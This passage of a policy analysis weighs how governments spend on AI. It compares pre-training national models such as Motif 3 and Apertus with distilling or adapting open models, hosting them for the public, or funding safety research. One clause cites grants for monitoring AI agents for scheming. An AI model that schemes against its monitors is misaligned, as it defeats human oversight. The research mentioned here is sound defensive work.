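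The government then eliminated Motif, the start-up that built the model, because users and expert reviewers ranked it last. Kan and colleagues call this baffling. The users knew which company's model they were testing, and the experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability, so the users may have noticed a real weakness, but a test that wasn't blind can't show whether they did. Motif 3 scored ten points higher than the next Korean model, so the best remaining entry scored about 37.

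Motif 3's cost is more encouraging. Kan and colleagues put its compute at about $15 million, including experiments, and the company has fewer than 30 staff. When they wrote in September, the model outscored the best American open models, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Meta and Amazon have since released stronger candidates for best American open model. The $15 million also leaves out salaries and data, and a small team today benefits from methods that Chinese developers worked out and published.

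Apertus started further behind. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* found that the 70-billion-parameter version usually scored below Llama 3.3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, which was then a year old, on knowledge and reasoning. Apertus does better on multilingual tasks, which its developers cared about most. They trained it on text in roughly 1,800 languages, and *Apertus* (2026) reports multilingual results close to those of the best fully open models and sometimes better than those of open-weight ones. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the CSCS announcement of version 1.5 that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

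The other European models are smaller or unfinished. EuroLLM-22B performs about as well as other models of its size. After a year, OpenEuroLLM had released research models with 2 billion parameters and was aiming for one with 8 billion, according to its *First year progress and next steps* (2026). The project's coordinator, Jan Hajič, said getting enough compute for the final models was still a problem, even after the grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours.

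Ai2's grant has produced better methods as well as models, including a new language-model design that distillation could not have supplied. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that this design needs about half as much training data in some cases, and that a video and image model with 8 billion parameters beats the institute's earlier 72-billion-parameter one on key benchmarks.

Adapted models do well on the tasks their funders chose. TechNode reports that a Singaporean model built on Qwen3-32B ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages. The European Commission's translation department further trained Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, on the EU's own professionally translated documents. Slator (2026) reports that the adapted model beat the original in every language tested on a benchmark of EU texts,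 and that it already runs the Commission's document summariser. These tests cover what the teams trained for, so the results show that the adaptation worked but are weak evidence of general ability.

### Switzerland's distilled models

The Apertus team has tried something close to what the claim recommends. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter Apertus as a teacher for three smaller models in *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*. They ran 1.7 trillion tokens of text through it once and stored its 256 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. The compressed data filled about 1.5 petabytes. All three smaller models then trained on this data, with 90% of the weight on matching the teacher's probabilities and 10% on predicting the actual next token.

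The whole process, including the teacher's pass over the text, took about 12% of the compute used to train the teacher. The table compares the largest student with its teacher and two open models of about the student's size. The scores come from multilingual tests after post-training.

| Model | Pre-training tokens | Average score | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B (teacher) | 15 trillion | 53.4% | 68.9% |
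| Apertus 4B (distilled) | 1.7 trillion | 47.3% | 55.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 11 trillion | 47.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 trillion | 52.1% | 73.3% |

The student kept 89% of its teacher's average score after training on about a ninth as many tokens, so distillation saved a lot of compute. But anyone who wanted a good small model could already download Qwen3-4B, which scored nearly as high as the teacher. The two smaller students trailed their Qwen counterparts by even more.

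Much of the gap seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, Apertus 4B scored 61.5% and Qwen3-4B 62.1% on a different set of tests. Panferov and colleagues reused the original Apertus post-training recipe and found that the students inherited its weaknesses in mathematics and following instructions. A stronger teacher might have fixed some of these, but the Apertus team promises users that they can inspect what went into the model. It could not keep that promise if it trained on answers from Qwen, whose training data is secret.

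### Little sign of a shift among funders

None of the funding announcements discussed here gives distillation or cheap open models as a reason to spend less on pre-training. If funders had accepted that reasoning, their decisions should have changed after the release of DeepSeek-R1 and its cheap distilled models in January 2025, or after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Current AI launched three weeks after R1, and OpenEuroLLM started at about the same time, too soon for R1 to have shaped either. Later programmes would have had time to respond, but they all pay for new pre-training. In June 2025 Korea announced its tournament for models trained from scratch, NSF and Nvidia funded Ai2's models the same year, and the EU opened its competition for a model with over 400 billion parameters in February 2026.

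Two programmes are closer to what the claim recommends. Singapore switched from Meta's model to Qwen in November 2025, and the next version of its own model used distillation, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. But Singapore was already building on another company's model, so the switch didn't change its approach. The European Commission's translators chose Mixtral because they wanted European technology, according to Slator. Mixtral dates from December 2023, so that preference left them with a base model two and a half years old.

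The clearest reaction since Kimi K3 has been in the opposite direction. After looking at the gap between Korean models and the frontier, Korea's science ministry concluded that it needed a bigger training effort. It said on 18 August that it might stop dividing its chips among several companies and concentrate them on one frontier-level model. Money Today quotes the vice minister, Ryu Je-myeong, as saying that leading countries increasingly treat AI models as national security assets.

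Lambert had reached the same conclusion a year earlier in his campaign, which he first called the American DeepSeek Project. Interconnects cites the success of Chinese open models as a reason to set up at least one American lab with more than 10,000 leading GPUs. It calls the $5 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 misleading, because developing such a model costs far more than the final training run. It also argues that programmes like NAIRR, which spread compute across many projects, can't produce a leading model.

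SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, rejects imitation. Teams in its €125 million competition had to propose something at least ten times better on a measure such as data efficiency or energy use. Jano Costard, who runs the agency's competitions, said in the announcement that copying what the leaders did five years ago would leave Europe "five years behind". Five years is an exaggeration, since open models are now months behind the frontier, but Costard is right that distillation alone can't put anyone ahead.

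It may be too early to see a response to Kimi K3, since public programmes take a long time to plan. But R1 is almost two years old, and it seems to have made funders want a DeepSeek of their own.

### Three ways to spend $100 million

This comparison assumes that renting one data-centre GPU costs $3 an hour. At that price, renting the ATOM Project's 10,000 GPUs would cost $100 million in less than five months. Slashdot reports Lambert's estimate that access to that many GPUs would cost "at least" $100 million.

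**Pre-training a model.** tsamardzic's course notes put the final run of Olmo 3, Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model, at about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or $4.2 million, and the largest Apertus model at about 6 million GPU-hours, or $18 million. The final run excludes exploratory work, which Ai2 estimates can take up 82% of a training effort. At that rate, Olmo 3 would have cost about $23 million in compute. Motif 3's $15 million includes experiments.

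Korea also spent about $45 million on data in the first round. If a funder spent the same on data and paid $10 million a year for staff, it would have $35 million left for compute over two years, enough for two models like Motif 3. Both would probably start out behind models that anyone can download for free. If the trend in task length that Mozilla measured continues, closed frontier models will handle tasks about 4.5 times as long one year later.

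The compute for adapting an open model is cheap. Singapore trained Qwen3-32B on another 100 billion tokens. Olmo 3 is the same size and was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, so 100 billion should take about a sixtieth of its GPU-hours, which comes to $70,000. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to train the models it distilled from R1. Generating a similar set with an open teacher model would cost $60,000 at Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens. Even if the team had to repeat both steps ten times, the total would be $1.3 million.

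Almost all of the money could therefore go to people who collect data, build tests and work with users. Laude plans to spend $10 million on each multi-year research lab, so $100 million would pay for ten. They would start from a model that scores about 50 and could switch to a better one whenever somebody released it, as Singapore has already done in moving from Qwen3-32B to Qwen3.6-27B. The data and tests remain useful after each switch.

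**Hosting for the public.** Someone who asks 20 questions a day and gets answers of 1,000 tokens each, including reasoning, uses 7.3 million output tokens a year. Serving that person would cost about $9 a year on DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $1.24 per million tokens (the most it would cost after the August price rise), and about $110 on Kimi K3, the better model. So $100 million would serve 11 million people for a year on V4 Flash or about 900,000 on K3, not counting input tokens and staff. Programmers with agents use far more tokens. One whose agent writes a million tokens a day would cost about $450 a year on V4 Flash and $5,500 on K3.

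| Use of $100 million | What it buys | Index score, summer 2026 | What is left later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Two models like Motif 3 | 47 | Outdated weights, data and an experienced team |
| Adapting open models | Ten teams for several years | About 50, higher in the chosen field | Data and tests that work with the next model |
| Hosting | A year of service for 900,000 to 11 million people | 50 to 57 | Nothing once the money runs out |

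A hosted service can stay up to date because the host can change models in a day. It is also the only one of the three that reaches people with no technical skills. But companies already offer free chatbots, so a public service would mostly help people who need privacy or a guarantee that no company will cut them off. CSCS is starting such a service for Swiss academics.

On these figures, a funder with a modest budget gets more useful capability from adapting an existing model than from pre-training a new one. The distilled weights are the least valuable part of what the funder buys, because a better free model will usually replace them within months.

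### Relying on other people's models

Adaptation works only as long as someone else keeps publishing strong base and teacher models. Kan and colleagues imagine a user in 2028 who has to keep data on site and is stuck with a 2027 model because no newer one is open. They argue that only a country that pre-trains its own model on its own chips can fully escape this risk.

Full independence is out of reach for nearly every funder. Even Korea has no competitive maker of AI accelerators and buys them from Nvidia. But partial insurance may be possible. At Motif's prices, a funder could spend 15% of a $100 million budget on the compute to pre-train one model and the rest on adaptation. The model would be mediocre, and the main benefit would be having a team that knew how to train the next one if free models were no longer available.

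Motif's low cost also weakens the original claim, which depends on pre-training being prohibitively expensive. That is true at the frontier, but for $15 million a funder can get a model about as far behind the frontier as Motif 3 was, and some governments may think that a fair price for owning it outright.

The law is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a public body can use open models as teachers instead of GPT and Claude, whose terms rule this out. Lambert lists DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo under the MIT licence, and Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Both licences let people use, modify and sell what they download. Since weaker teachers sometimes produce better students, a funder may not lose much by avoiding the closed models.

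Some of the strongest open models come with conditions. Meta's Muse Spark Open has the same $20 million revenue limit for inference companies as Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review above $10 billion. A free public service would not reach these limits, but a company that later built on the funder's work might.

The teacher model's provenance is harder to deal with. A ministry that lawfully distils from an Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu model might still end up in an awkward dispute because of Anthropic's accusations against those companies. Funders who care about this can use gpt-oss or Gemma as the teacher, or train their own as the Swiss did, but they will probably get a weaker model.

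### Whether anyone would use the results

Developers overwhelmingly build on companies' models. Sequoia Capital, citing *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), puts Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models at 69% in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. A ministry's model has to compete with these company models. Most of the programmes above do not publish how many people use their models.

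The Swiss examples suggest a small but real demand. According to CSCS, the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents on its own machines. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. A Qwen model on the same machines could probably do both jobs, but Samuel Hufschmid, an editor at Bajour, said the newsroom values knowing what it is building on, and Qwen can't offer that.

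Researchers have a stronger reason to want such models. Studying how a fact's frequency in the training data affects what a model learns requires access to that data, and Ai2 quotes an Oxford researcher who used Olmo for this. Download counts would be a poor measure of that work's value.

Public money should also achieve more where companies see no market. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Frontier developers are unlikely to do this well, because the language has almost no commercial market and the communities that own the data may not want to hand it over. A small distilled model could be enough for such a project. The project lacks recordings and people to check the results, and a modest grant can pay for both.

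Funders could also pay to make existing models easier to use. In Mozilla's survey, 22% of developers complained that open models lacked specialised support, and 18% had trouble comparing them. Another publicly funded model would help only the smaller group who found existing models inadequate, and only if it were better than Qwen.

### Whether safety work would do more good

The same $100 million would pay for about 200 safety research projects, judging by the average grant in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It lists 11 projects that shared just over $5 million, including work on monitoring AI agents for scheming and on detecting biological threats. Defensive work can be cheap too. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment cost a little over $100,000 and found a flaw that Mozilla then fixed.

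A field that small may not have 200 more good projects ready to start, and other donors are beginning to fund it. Granted AI (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans $1 billion of grants for 2026, with "AI resilience" as one of four areas. Safety researchers may reasonably prefer a funder with no stake in an AI company, which is a reason to spend public money on safety even if total funding is already growing.

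Critics might also worry that public money would fund misuse. A subsidised model that trails the best free ones adds little to what attackers can already do. For the same reason, it adds little for other users, except in the neglected languages and fields that have no comparable model. The misuse objection would become serious if a programme like Korea's reached the frontier and still published its weights.

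Both camps should find testing the easiest part of the claim to support. One of the Laude Institute's first small grants went to Terminal-Bench, which developers of open and closed models now use to measure their agents. The Commission's translation department has published a test of more than 1,000 questions that covers 16 official EU languages. Professional translators and students translated the questions from an existing benchmark, MMLU, without starting from machine translations. Governments can also pay for safety tests of open models with their safeguards removed, which stay useful wherever the next strong release comes from.
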